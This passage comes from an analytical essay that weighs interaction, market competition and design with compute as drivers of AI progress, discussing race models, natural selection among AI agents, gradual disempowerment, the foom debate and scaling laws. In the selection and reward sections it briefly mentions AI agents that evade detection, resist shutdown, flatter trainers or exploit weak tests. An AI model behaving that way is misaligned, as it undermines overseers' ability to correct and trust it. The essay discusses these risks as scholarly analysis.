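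One of Kim and colleagues' examples makes the second possibility plausible. The model had to reach 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph and gave a wrong answer that used numbers it didn't have, such as 2.5. With steering, it tried one combination after another for several times as long and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted conversational behaviours, but they did not adjust the jump from 27.1% to 54.8%. They could settle the matter by letting the unsteered model keep trying until it had written as much as the steered one.

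The negative steering result is also a problem for them. If simulated debate produced much of the model's ordinary ability, suppressing it should have lowered accuracy sharply, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. They could answer that this small model had little debate to suppress. In that case, the experiment shows that a push towards surprise can improve a weak reasoner, but it doesn't explain why strong reasoners are strong. The experiment did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself, and the effect on one arithmetic game may not carry over to chemistry or law.

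### Training on dialogues and monologues

Kim and colleagues also looked for conversation during training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with no instruction tuning, on Countdown. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%, with no reward for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts of perspective became more common. By step 120, the judge identified two characters, who referred to themselves as "we".

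This result fits the idea that rewarding accuracy encourages something like debate, but it doesn't show that debate caused the improvement, because checking and backtracking increased at the same time. Shifts of perspective became rarer again after about step 160, as the model found answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased, which is unexpected if the model works like a society that benefits from combining its members' views. The word "we" is also weak evidence, since mathematicians who work alone often use it.

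Another experiment comes closer to testing causation. A larger model wrote solutions to 600 Countdown puzzles in two formats, one a discussion among two to four characters and the other a single voice reasoning to the same answer. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a small model on one format or the other, then gave all the copies the same reinforcement learning.

| Small model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
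|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

The dialogues clearly helped early in training, but it's less clear that they improved the final result. Kim and colleagues write that models trained on dialogues reach a higher final accuracy than the others, but they also write in a caption that both kinds eventually converge. If they do converge, dialogue saves training time but doesn't give the model an ability it would otherwise lack.

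The dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of voices. The larger model's prompt for the dialogues included a note that disagreements could be helpful, and in the sample dialogue a character stops to recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight to the answer and checks it once. The dialogues may therefore have taught the small models how to recover from a mistake, which monologues can also teach. A fairer comparison would include monologues in which the speaker makes a mistake, notices it and tries something else. If models trained on dialogues still did better, the case for a society of thought would be much stronger.

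Kim and colleagues found that the benefit carried over to an unrelated task. After training on dialogues about Countdown, models learned faster to tell true political claims from false ones. But this test compared them with models that had no preliminary training, so training on monologues might have helped just as much.

### What an inner debate would mean for real groups

Supporters of a society of thought can reply that checking and dialogue are not opposed, because people learned to check their own reasoning by arguing with others. Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend a version of this idea for AI. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that a child's mental abilities appear first between people and only later inside the child. Similarly, they expect a model to become a good critic of its own reasoning by practising on rigorous disputes with others,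 and to judge its reasoning too leniently if it learns from flattering conversations.

If every self-correction counts as social, however, no chain of thought could be evidence against the theory. Musat and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing an experiment that could refute their hypothesis. They would train some agents on solitary reasoning and others on disputes among several agents, then test both groups on unfamiliar tasks. They would give up the hypothesis if the first group did as well as the second. Kim and colleagues came close to this design when they trained small models on dialogues and monologues, but a single model wrote all the characters' lines, so the small models learned from simulated disputes.

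Even a successful test wouldn't show that AI should consist of many agents. The voices in a chain of thought come from one network, share one reward for the right answer, and can read everything the others write. Separate agents can have private information and conflicting goals, and they can refuse to cooperate or lie. A simulated debate avoids these difficulties, but it also lacks what makes real groups useful, since a voice in one model can't know anything that the model doesn't. Such a debate isn't interaction between agents in the ordinary sense. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a chain of thought is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind simulating that discussion.

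If simulated debate works well, it could even count against the larger vision of Evans and colleagues, because a single model that can argue with itself may have less need for other agents. Musat and colleagues conclude roughly this. They want to bring the friction of social life inside the agent, and they don't think adding more agents is the way to improve reasoning. They also warn that agents in a debate often give in to a confident mistake, because debate rewards agreement more than truth.

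Evans and colleagues would answer that a chain of thought is only one conversation, like the transcript of a town meeting. Effective organisations also have hierarchies, specialists and several discussions at once, and AI researchers have hardly begun to use what social scientists know about them. Applying this knowledge to AI is a reasonable research programme, and it might succeed even if Kim and colleagues are wrong about what happens inside a single model. But it relies heavily on design, because someone has to choose the hierarchy and the roles. Its supporters would also have to show that an organisation of agents does better than one model with the same compute.

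## The view that competition and selection set the course

Other researchers look outside AI systems for what drives progress, to the interaction among the companies that build them, the customers who buy them and the states that fear falling behind. They accept that developers design their systems deliberately, but argue that rivals and customers determine which designs a developer can sustain and which ones spread.

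### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of such rivalry, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

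The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's enmity towards the other teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, most teams differ so much in capability that dropping all precautions, which adds only 1 to a team's score, seldom changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, even a small cut in safety can win the race.

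Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. This gives the other team a reason to cut its safety as well.

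The cutting stops when both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, where each can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A further cut to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning to 59.5%, but lower its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238. Going back up to 0.6 would give it 0.405 × 0.6, or 0.243. Neither team can gain by changing alone, so they are in equilibrium, with a 50% chance of disaster. This is a social dilemma, because both teams would do twice as well with complete safety. Since they cut their precautions equally, the more capable team still wins, as it would with complete safety.

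In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Other formulas cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
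| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by making its own victory dangerous. But the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

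Less intuitively, information also raises the risk. In the two-team race with e = 1, a team that knows its own capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/2. A team with the highest possible capability, c = 1, chooses 0.5, as it would without knowing its capability, and every weaker team chooses less. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A leader with a capability of 0.8 whose rival is at 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.1.

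The model therefore predicts that developers will cut precautions when a rival is close behind and restore them when their lead grows. It doesn't represent time, so it can't predict whether rivalry makes AI advance faster. But it shows how rivalry could determine how carefully developers build AI, even though each developer chooses its own precautions.

### Races that go on

Real companies compete repeatedly, and may be competing for more than one prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Coming first may also bring little advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the regulations. Askell and her colleagues still expect rivalry to weaken safety if being first brings at least a moderate advantage,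 but they think companies have ways to cooperate.

Suppose two companies each earn 6 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 0. In a single round, cutting corners earns a company 2 more whatever the other does.

Now suppose that each company stays careful until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners in every later round. If there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, the game lasts two rounds on average, and a company that stays careful can expect to earn 6 per round, or 12 in total. A company that cuts corners from the start earns 8 in the first round and 2 in each later one. It can expect one later round, for a total of 10, so staying careful earns more. If the chance of another round is only 20%, staying careful earns 7.5 on average and cutting corners earns 8.5.

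Defenders of the race model can also use this result, as Askell and colleagues concede. They write that if AI advances very quickly, responsible development may be more like a game played once, because a company that falls behind may never get to respond. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a lead in AI can become permanent.

Conditions other than repetition also help companies cooperate. In Askell and colleagues' analysis, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone is careful, and lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one.

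Customers could change these incentives by preferring the more careful company. A company that cut corners alone might then earn 5 instead of 8, and its careful rival 1 instead of 0. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p would expect to earn 6p + (1 − p) from being careful and 5p + 2(1 − p) from cutting corners, so being careful is better when p is above 1/2. With the original payoffs, cutting corners is better in a single round for any value of p.

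Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs too expensive for them. The same pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it might harm never bought it, and a company can move to a country with looser rules.

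An industry can also regulate itself. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through a joint institute, which has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear institute may do better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties, so goodwill among AI companies may not be enough to make self-regulation work.

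If cooperation works as they describe, companies should keep their precautions when rivals can see them and respond, and drop them when agreements become hard to check. In the race model, by contrast, more information usually makes things worse. Learning that a rival is nearly as capable can encourage a company to cut corners, but evidence that the rival is keeping its promises can reassure it. Researchers can use the record of releases and pauses to test the theories only if they distinguish between these two kinds of information.

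### Natural selection among AI systems

The companies in these models calculate what they will gain, but Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition could shape AI even if nobody made such calculations. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, whose later versions resemble earlier ones, and in which some variants spread faster than others, but it doesn't require genes.

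AI systems seem to meet these conditions. Companies adapt agents to different tasks, developers reuse old code and data in new systems, and some products win more customers than others. Web browsers went through a similar process. Internet Explorer lost its users as better browsers appeared, and the technology underlying Google's Chrome spread even to Edge, Microsoft's replacement for Internet Explorer.

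Repeated selection can turn a small advantage into a large majority. Suppose 1% of companies use a certain variant of an AI agent, so that the odds of finding it in a given company are 1 to 99. If those odds grow by 10% each time companies choose agents, they grow by a factor of 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97, in 48 rounds, and about half of the companies then use the variant. After another 48 rounds, about 99% do. This can happen without any agent changing or anyone planning it. If companies choose agents once a year, the variant takes about half a century to reach half of them, but if they choose every week, it takes less than a year. Hendrycks likewise stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years.

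Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. Agents that are harder to switch off will also tend to last longer. He concludes that even if some developers build altruistic agents, less altruistic ones from other developers will outcompete them.

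One objection is that selection by developers is itself a method of design. Developers choose which variants to keep, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed. A breeder who gets gentle dogs by keeping only the gentlest puppies deserves the credit. Hendrycks himself imagines a case where one trustworthy company dominates the whole market and its researchers' intentions shape nearly all advanced AI.

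He considers that story highly improbable. A breeder decides which dogs in the kennel have puppies, but a developer that discards a profitable variant can't stop a rival from selling something similar. People can also select only for what they notice. Hendrycks observes that people who train an AI reward answers they believe to be true, so it may learn to tell them what they expect to hear. Selection counts as design only to the extent that the people choosing control the alternatives and can see what they are choosing. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination among competitors could thwart natural selection.

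The step from selection to selfishness is weaker. Selection spreads whatever people adopt, and customers may prefer agents that don't cheat them. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" so broadly that it often covers an AI that takes over someone's job, and might cover a washing machine. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, even includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. If almost any successful AI counts as selfish, the prediction that successful AIs will be selfish is not alarming. The prediction is more useful if it is about traits such as deceiving owners or resisting shutdown.

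Hendrycks supports his argument with the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later programs learned chess through self-play, and developers of language models have discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. He blames competition for this loss of control. But learned systems also performed better, so a developer without rivals might well have made the same change.

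A better test would track a trait that sells well but that most developers say they don't want. If selection dominates, the trait should spread at roughly the rate expected from its commercial advantage. If developers keep it rare for years, they have more control than Hendrycks thinks. Like imitation, selection can spread only what already exists, so it may explain the direction AI takes but not where new abilities come from.

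### When it doesn't matter who takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks some harmful outcomes could arrive no matter which companies or AI systems take the steps that lead to them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) compares such a process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

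His main example is a story about a "production web". Companies start to use AI managers, and companies without them fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, until they no longer need anyone outside the web. At first they sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can show in court that the companies do harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

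Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing companies as customers, as they did in the first version, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose influence. All the versions end the same way because a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. He treats the race to cut safety as another example of this pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, says that in such cases the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, matters more than what particular firms do.

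However, the versions are all fiction, so their shared ending shows only that Critch finds it plausible in each one. One reviewer of the post praised it highly but thought it portrayed markets as too efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate everything.

The story also needs a reason why efficient production would lead to people losing control. An automated company could produce as cheaply as its rivals and still pay dividends to human owners, who could spend them on farmland and clean water. A defender of Critch's view might reply that owners keep control only by checking what their AI managers do, which slows the company down. The strength of this reply depends on how much the delay would cost, since most firms could tolerate losing 1% of their profits but few could tolerate losing half.

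Critch doesn't think every such process is bad, and he recommends both making individual systems safe and changing how companies compete. If he is right, reforming one company should change little, because others will take over its role, while new rules for the whole market should change a lot. For example, if a leading developer withdrew a risky product, its rivals would soon offer the same thing. But that might happen even if he is wrong, because the product could be easy to invent, so the effect of market-wide rules is better evidence.

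### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose control even if each AI system did what its users asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because these systems can't function without people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or boycotting companies, but also without trying, because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and armies need soldiers who will obey. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it.

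As AI systems become able to do more of the work people do, firms and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't. People then earn less as workers, so they have less influence as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Governments could also come to depend less on people for security. They have to allow for soldiers and police officers sometimes refusing orders, but they might not have to with machines.

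Culture could also come to depend less on people. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot met a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. The conversations they posted and the news stories about Sydney became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this pattern spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily. It did little harm, but it shows how a trait can pass from one company's model to another's without anyone designing it to.

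Kulveit and colleagues argue that one healthy institution might not be able to correct the others. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, they say citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The argument is a strong warning against relying on one remedy, but it doesn't show that every combination of remedies would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene.

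*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because if people lost their wages, AI companies could lose the customers who pay for further progress, or voters could stop the companies while votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues can answer the point about customers, since they expect a growing share of the economy to serve AI systems' own operations. The point about voters is harder to answer, because it depends on whether people notice their loss of power in time.

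Rising wages wouldn't refute the theory that Kulveit and colleagues propose. In their simplified graph, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do everything. They suggest tracking other things, such as labour's share of national output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular content that people create. Most of these would also change if AI were merely a very useful technology. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that governments and companies will respond less to people as they need them less, even where people keep the same votes and legal rights.

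## The view that design and compute drive progress

The main rival to these views is that AI progress comes from the people who design AI systems and the computers those systems run on. Its supporters disagree about what matters most. Some expect progress to come from a few deep insights into how thinking works. Others expect simple, general methods to work best as compute grows. Still others think developers determine what AI becomes mainly by choosing what a model learns from and what it is rewarded for.

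### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts, mostly from 2008, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world within weeks ("foom"). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it could. He argued that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, so a small team with the right insights might build such an AI alone. The economist Robin Hanson was also talking about design, but he expected progress to come from interaction among many developers, who trade parts and knowledge.

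Much of the argument was about whether an AI's improvements would stay with that AI. Yudkowsky thought they would, because AIs would have trouble sharing what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and even two copies of one program would need a special language to exchange those concepts. Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different architectures, and in 2008 almost every ambitious AI project had its own. An AI could change its own code more easily than it could sell the change to others, so it would keep its gains and build on them.

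Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many varieties and then converge on a standard. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. Developers who share a standard can use one another's improvements, so they usually beat loners who start from scratch. His favourite example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without coming to dominate any field. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

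Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair comparison, because better tools left their designers' minds unchanged, while an AI could redesign its own mind.

After a live debate in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights are. Yudkowsky had argued that humans dominate chimpanzees because of a better brain architecture, so another such improvement might matter as much. Hanson credited cumulative culture instead. He has kept to his view of innovation, pointing out in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that if citations measure a paper's importance, no academic field advances mainly through a few huge leaps.

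### How the two predictions fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post written when GPT-4 was current, checks the debate's predictions against what happened. For each prediction, it compares how surprised Yudkowsky's and Hanson's readers would have been, and it gives Hanson a slight lead overall.

Hanson considered Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, promising. Yudkowsky disagreed and was clearly right, since language models overtook it without using it. Hanson did better on standards, because most developers settled on one kind of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text.

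Hanson's view of compute also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. In 2012, an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the modern AI boom, largely because its developers used graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network in a week. Further progress relied on even more compute.

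Readers of the post disputed some of these verdicts. One pointed out that developers mostly train new models without reusing anything from the old ones, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Another imagined sending either modern chips or modern algorithms back to 2008, and thought the algorithms would help more because researchers who had them would know what chips to buy or build. This is a good challenge to the view that compute alone drives progress, though one could reply that those researchers would still have had to wait for the chips.

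The evidence favours Hanson on the size of insights. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithms largely to many small changes, and less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Breakthroughs still matter, since many of the small changes are refinements of the transformer. But the number of small changes means that designers depend heavily on one another's work. A team working alone would have had to make thousands of improvements itself instead of copying them from published papers.

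### General methods and growing compute

Sutton gives human insight less credit than Yudkowsky did. *The Bitter Lesson* describes several fields in which methods built on human knowledge lost to methods that used more computation. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, entries that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In chess, programs designed to capture human understanding of the game lost to programs that searched enormous numbers of moves, and the same happened in Go twenty years later.

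Sutton attributes this pattern to the length of research projects. Researchers tend to treat their compute as fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. This works at first, but the added knowledge often makes the system more complicated and less able to use the much larger amounts of compute that become available soon after the project ends.

Designers are still needed under this argument, because someone has to find the general methods. Sutton also mentions that modern vision systems use convolution, which looks for the same pattern at every position in an image. Convolution builds in the human assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture, and that assumption has lasted. His advice therefore works better as a warning against building in too much knowledge than as a rule against building in any.

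Sutton's warning could also apply to groups of agents. He says developers shouldn't build simple ways of thinking about "multiple agents" into a mind, because the real world is too complicated for them. By the same reasoning, researchers who design hierarchies and roles for AI agents by hand may get worse results than those who let agents find a good organisation through search and learning.

How much of the recent growth comes from design, and how much from hardware? The three yearly growth factors that Genewein and colleagues estimate multiply to about 11. To divide the credit among them, it helps to count doublings, since these add up where the factors multiply:

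| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Doublings a year | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Higher spending | 2.5 | 1.3 | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 1.6 | 45% |

Algorithms thus account for a little under half of the growth. Some estimates put their yearly factor at 6, which would raise their share to 58%. The shares measure how fast each input grew, but they don't show what would have happened without it. For example, an algorithm that needs a warehouse full of chips would have been useless to someone with one desktop computer. The shares also don't show how much of the spending was a response to rivals.

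If effective compute kept growing tenfold each year, it would be 10 billion times larger after a decade. It would still grow fast if spending stopped rising, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would cut the cost of running today's AI at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that takes $1 billion of compute now would take about $950 worth in ten years (10⁹ ÷ 4¹⁰). Prices for a given level of test performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in recent studies, partly because sellers compete.

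### What a scaling law predicts

Supporters of compute also rely on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. A simple one is

L = a × C^(−b),

where C is the compute used in pretraining and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers find the constants a and b by training smaller models and fitting a curve to the results.

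In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published influential scaling laws for language models, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. If a model has a loss of 3, ten times as much compute lowers it by 11%, to 3 × 10^(−0.05), or 2.67. Halving the loss from 3 to 1.5 takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. If compute grew tenfold a year, that would take six years.

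This is good evidence for design in one respect, because developers could choose a budget, predict the loss and get roughly that loss with no other learner involved. But the formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 2.67 can do. It may be able to write a working program that the earlier model couldn't, or it may just be slightly better at guessing the next word. Scaling laws also hold only over a limited range, and Genewein and colleagues note that simple ones sometimes break down.

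The 2020 formula is now mostly of historical interest as a guide to progress, because its single term for compute, C, can't show how best to divide a budget among pretraining, post-training and running the finished model. Returns from reinforcement learning also depend on which tasks the model practises and how it's scored, so developers' choices of tasks and scoring matter as much as the size of the budget.

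### Choosing the data and the reward

Two developers with the same network and chips can still build very different systems if they choose different training data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of deciding whether code should make up 5% or 15% of the training text. It also notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, credited more people with work on data than on architecture, and even more with work on infrastructure. Author counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that choosing data was a large part of the job.

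Kim and colleagues' experiment also supports this view. Their small models learned faster after training on dialogues than after training on monologues, which shows that the choice of training text matters, whether or not debate itself helps.

The reward matters just as much. If a programming model is rewarded for passing tests, it may learn to write good programs or to exploit weak tests. More compute makes either outcome more likely, so it can't replace a good choice of reward. This version of the design view is the most modest of the three and probably the easiest to defend. It's also the easiest to combine with interaction, since developers can choose to train a model on exchanges with other agents.

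### Learning from the world

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data could improve AI only up to a point, and that agents would increasingly learn from the results of their own actions. Where possible, the reward would come from effects in the world rather than a person's opinion of the agent's plan. For example, an agent that designs batteries could be rewarded for how long they last.

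This proposal conflicts with both sides. Chemistry already contains more problems than any engineer could write, and the agent can work on them alone. It therefore wouldn't need other learners, which Leibo and colleagues think are necessary because engineers can't write enough problems. The agent would also depend less on its developers than a model trained on text they had selected, because nobody designed chemistry.

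A supporter of interaction might object that learning from the world is slow. A battery that should last ten years takes a long time to test, whereas two copies of a Go program can play thousands of games in a day. Many of the most useful things to learn also involve other people. An agent that learns to negotiate from the results of its negotiations is learning from the world and from other learners at once. Supporters of design can add that someone still has to choose what to measure. If only lifespan is measured, the chosen battery may last for decades but be prone to catching fire. Even so, if agents learn a lot from experiments without other learners, the claim that interaction is necessary for progress will be hard to defend.

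### When AI systems do the research

Design could also speed up if AI systems help design their successors. This was Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a sudden takeoff. For decades, computing power had doubled about every eighteen months while researchers' brains stayed the same, and he asked what would happen once computers did the research.

Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months and makes the researchers twice as fast. The second then takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. The total time never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and mathematically it reaches infinity in a finite time.

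Hanson objected that researchers make the easiest improvements first. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work exactly offsets the researchers' extra speed, and doublings keep arriving every 18 months. If each takes three times as much work, doublings arrive more and more slowly. The outcome therefore depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up, and knowing that a feedback loop exists isn't enough to tell.

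AI systems can already do large amounts of technical work. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list from 2026 include the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form a computer can check. But neither is AI research, and both have a fairly clear standard of success, since the new program should do what the old one did and a proof should be valid. There is no such standard for deciding which AI experiment is worth running, and a large training run can take weeks however quickly an AI writes the code.

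Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind say the automation of AI research "has only just begun". They think it plausible that reasoning models are already helping to produce better training data for later models. They expect physical and other limits to slow any such feedback loop eventually, but they don't know when. Yudkowsky feared that a small team would pull away from everyone else. That hasn't happened so far, but the part of his argument about AI doing AI research is only now becoming testable.

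If AI systems do come to carry out AI research, their success would only partly support the view that design drives progress. A developer who approves an AI's changes without understanding them is designing less than before. And if thousands of agents do the research by dividing the work and criticising one another's results, their success would also support the view that intelligence belongs to groups.

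### Choosing the conditions and choosing the results

The best objection to the other views is that interaction in AI rarely starts by itself, since people set its conditions, both in self-play and in teams of agents. If agents improve only under some of these conditions, it seems odd to credit the interaction rather than the people who made it useful.

However, choosing the conditions doesn't specify the results, just as a town council that opens a Saturday market doesn't set the price of tomatoes. Sutton similarly writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". He wants developers to build systems that discover things, and they wouldn't need those systems if they already knew what the systems would find.

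Scaling also depended on text that AI developers didn't write. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are more like writing, markets and bureaucracies than like individual minds. Like these, the models give people access to what other people have worked out. A scaling law that counts only compute leaves out those people's contribution, because it treats the supply of text as given.

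Hanson nearly made this point in 2008 when he told Yudkowsky that an AI would need "to inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero against this claim, because it became better than any human at Go without studying human games. Hanson thought this was weak evidence, since his view had always allowed for narrow systems that lacked this heritage. Language models, which are much more general than AlphaGo Zero, learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

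Supporters of design and compute reply that most of this text existed long before anyone could build a good language model from it. The text's social origin can explain much of what models know, but not why they improved so quickly when they did, which the growth of compute and the work of designers explain better.

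## Does training against other agents produce abilities a lone learner misses?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it always had an opponent. If learners need other learners, an agent that trains with an improving opponent should gain abilities that a lone agent never acquires, however much compute it uses, and some of those abilities should be useful outside the training game. People who think design and compute drive progress expect a lone learner to do just as well if it gets equally suitable problems and the same compute.

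### Hide-and-seek and curiosity

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Up to three hiders and three seekers shared a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and any agent could grab an object or lock it in place. The hiders scored 1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse. The agents received no reward for touching the objects. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

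The agents first learned to run away and to chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to climb in with a ramp, but the hiders needed only 10 million more to start dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought the agents would learn no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let an agent hold the box beneath it and push itself along without touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

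This is a clear case of an autocurriculum, since each new strategy created the problem that the next one solved. It also took a lot of compute and some careful design. The hiders learned to defend against ramps in 34 hours when each update used 64,000 fragments of play, but they never learned to with 16,000. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the surroundings less. The researchers doubt that the agents would get past the sixth stage without changes to the game.

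For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without an opponent, using a simple curiosity reward for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. A lone agent moved the boxes a lot when the reward depended only on where the boxes were, but much less when it depended on everything the agent could observe. Curiosity therefore worked best when a person had chosen what was worth exploring, which competition didn't require. But the curious agents also had a different goal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the opponent's contribution. The researchers also trained them until their behaviour settled, rather than with equal compute.

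The skills learned in hide-and-seek hardly carried over to other tasks. On five tests with the same kinds of objects, the training helped slightly with three, such as locking boxes in a hidden order. The agents rewarded for curiosity were slightly better at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build a shelter around an object a little more slowly than agents trained from scratch, even though they had often built shelters in their game.

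### What AlphaZero did without

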